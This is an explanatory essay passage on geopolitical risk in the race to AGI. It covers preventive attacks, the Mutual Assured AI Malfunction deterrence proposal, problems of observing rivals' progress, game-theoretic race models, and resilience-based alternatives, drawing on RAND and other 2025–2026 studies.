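Much of the debate about AI powers concerns what states might do before such systems meet. In a 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether a state might attack to stop a rival from developing AGI, or to keep AGI to itself. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that an attack to preserve a monopoly is more likely than one to prevent a monopoly.

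The newsletter Import AI lists the study's four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. Leaders would have to estimate all four without having seen AGI change the balance of power. According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first state with AGI will keep its lead. This finding is a judgement about politics, and there is no past attack of this kind to check it against.

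RAND's exercises with human participants support the same conclusion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to develop it recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises show how a belief about an unseen technology can affect advice, but not whether the belief is true.

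Fearon thinks fears of a decisive advantage are exaggerated where nuclear weapons are involved. To destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike, a state would need an enormous number of things to go right in an operation it could never fully test. The rival could also choose its moves by privately tossing a coin, and even a superintelligence would lack the information to predict them. But Karl Mueller, in the same Perry World House and RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. Leaders who wrongly believe a rival could disarm them might attack first to prevent it.

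Two other contributors disagree about the speed of the race. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers that racing makes developers cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on transparency as well as speed, but a state that fears an attack on its laboratories has good reason to hide them.

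### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. States would be ready to sabotage any rival project that raced towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead.

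The scheme is untested, and a state could hardly demonstrate its best cyberattacks in advance without helping its rivals block them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises another difficulty: states would need to observe each other's progress reliably.

Even fairly good surveillance could mislead a state deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the project is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80% of cases where a project is close and 10% of cases where it is not. After an alarm, the chance that the project was close would be only about 14%. If every alarm led to an attack, about six attacks in seven would hit projects that were not close. In practice, nobody could measure the 80% or the 10%, because no agency has watched a project reach superintelligence.

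*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but one that would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Formal models of the race to AGI do not settle the matter, because their predictions depend on payoffs that their designers assume and nobody has yet observed. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if they cooperated. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models several versions of the race as games and suggests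 that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation.

Some critics would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new weapons. This strategy does not require knowing who will reach AGI first or when. Planners must still guess which attacks to prepare for, but misplaced defences are usually easier to correct than a preventive war.
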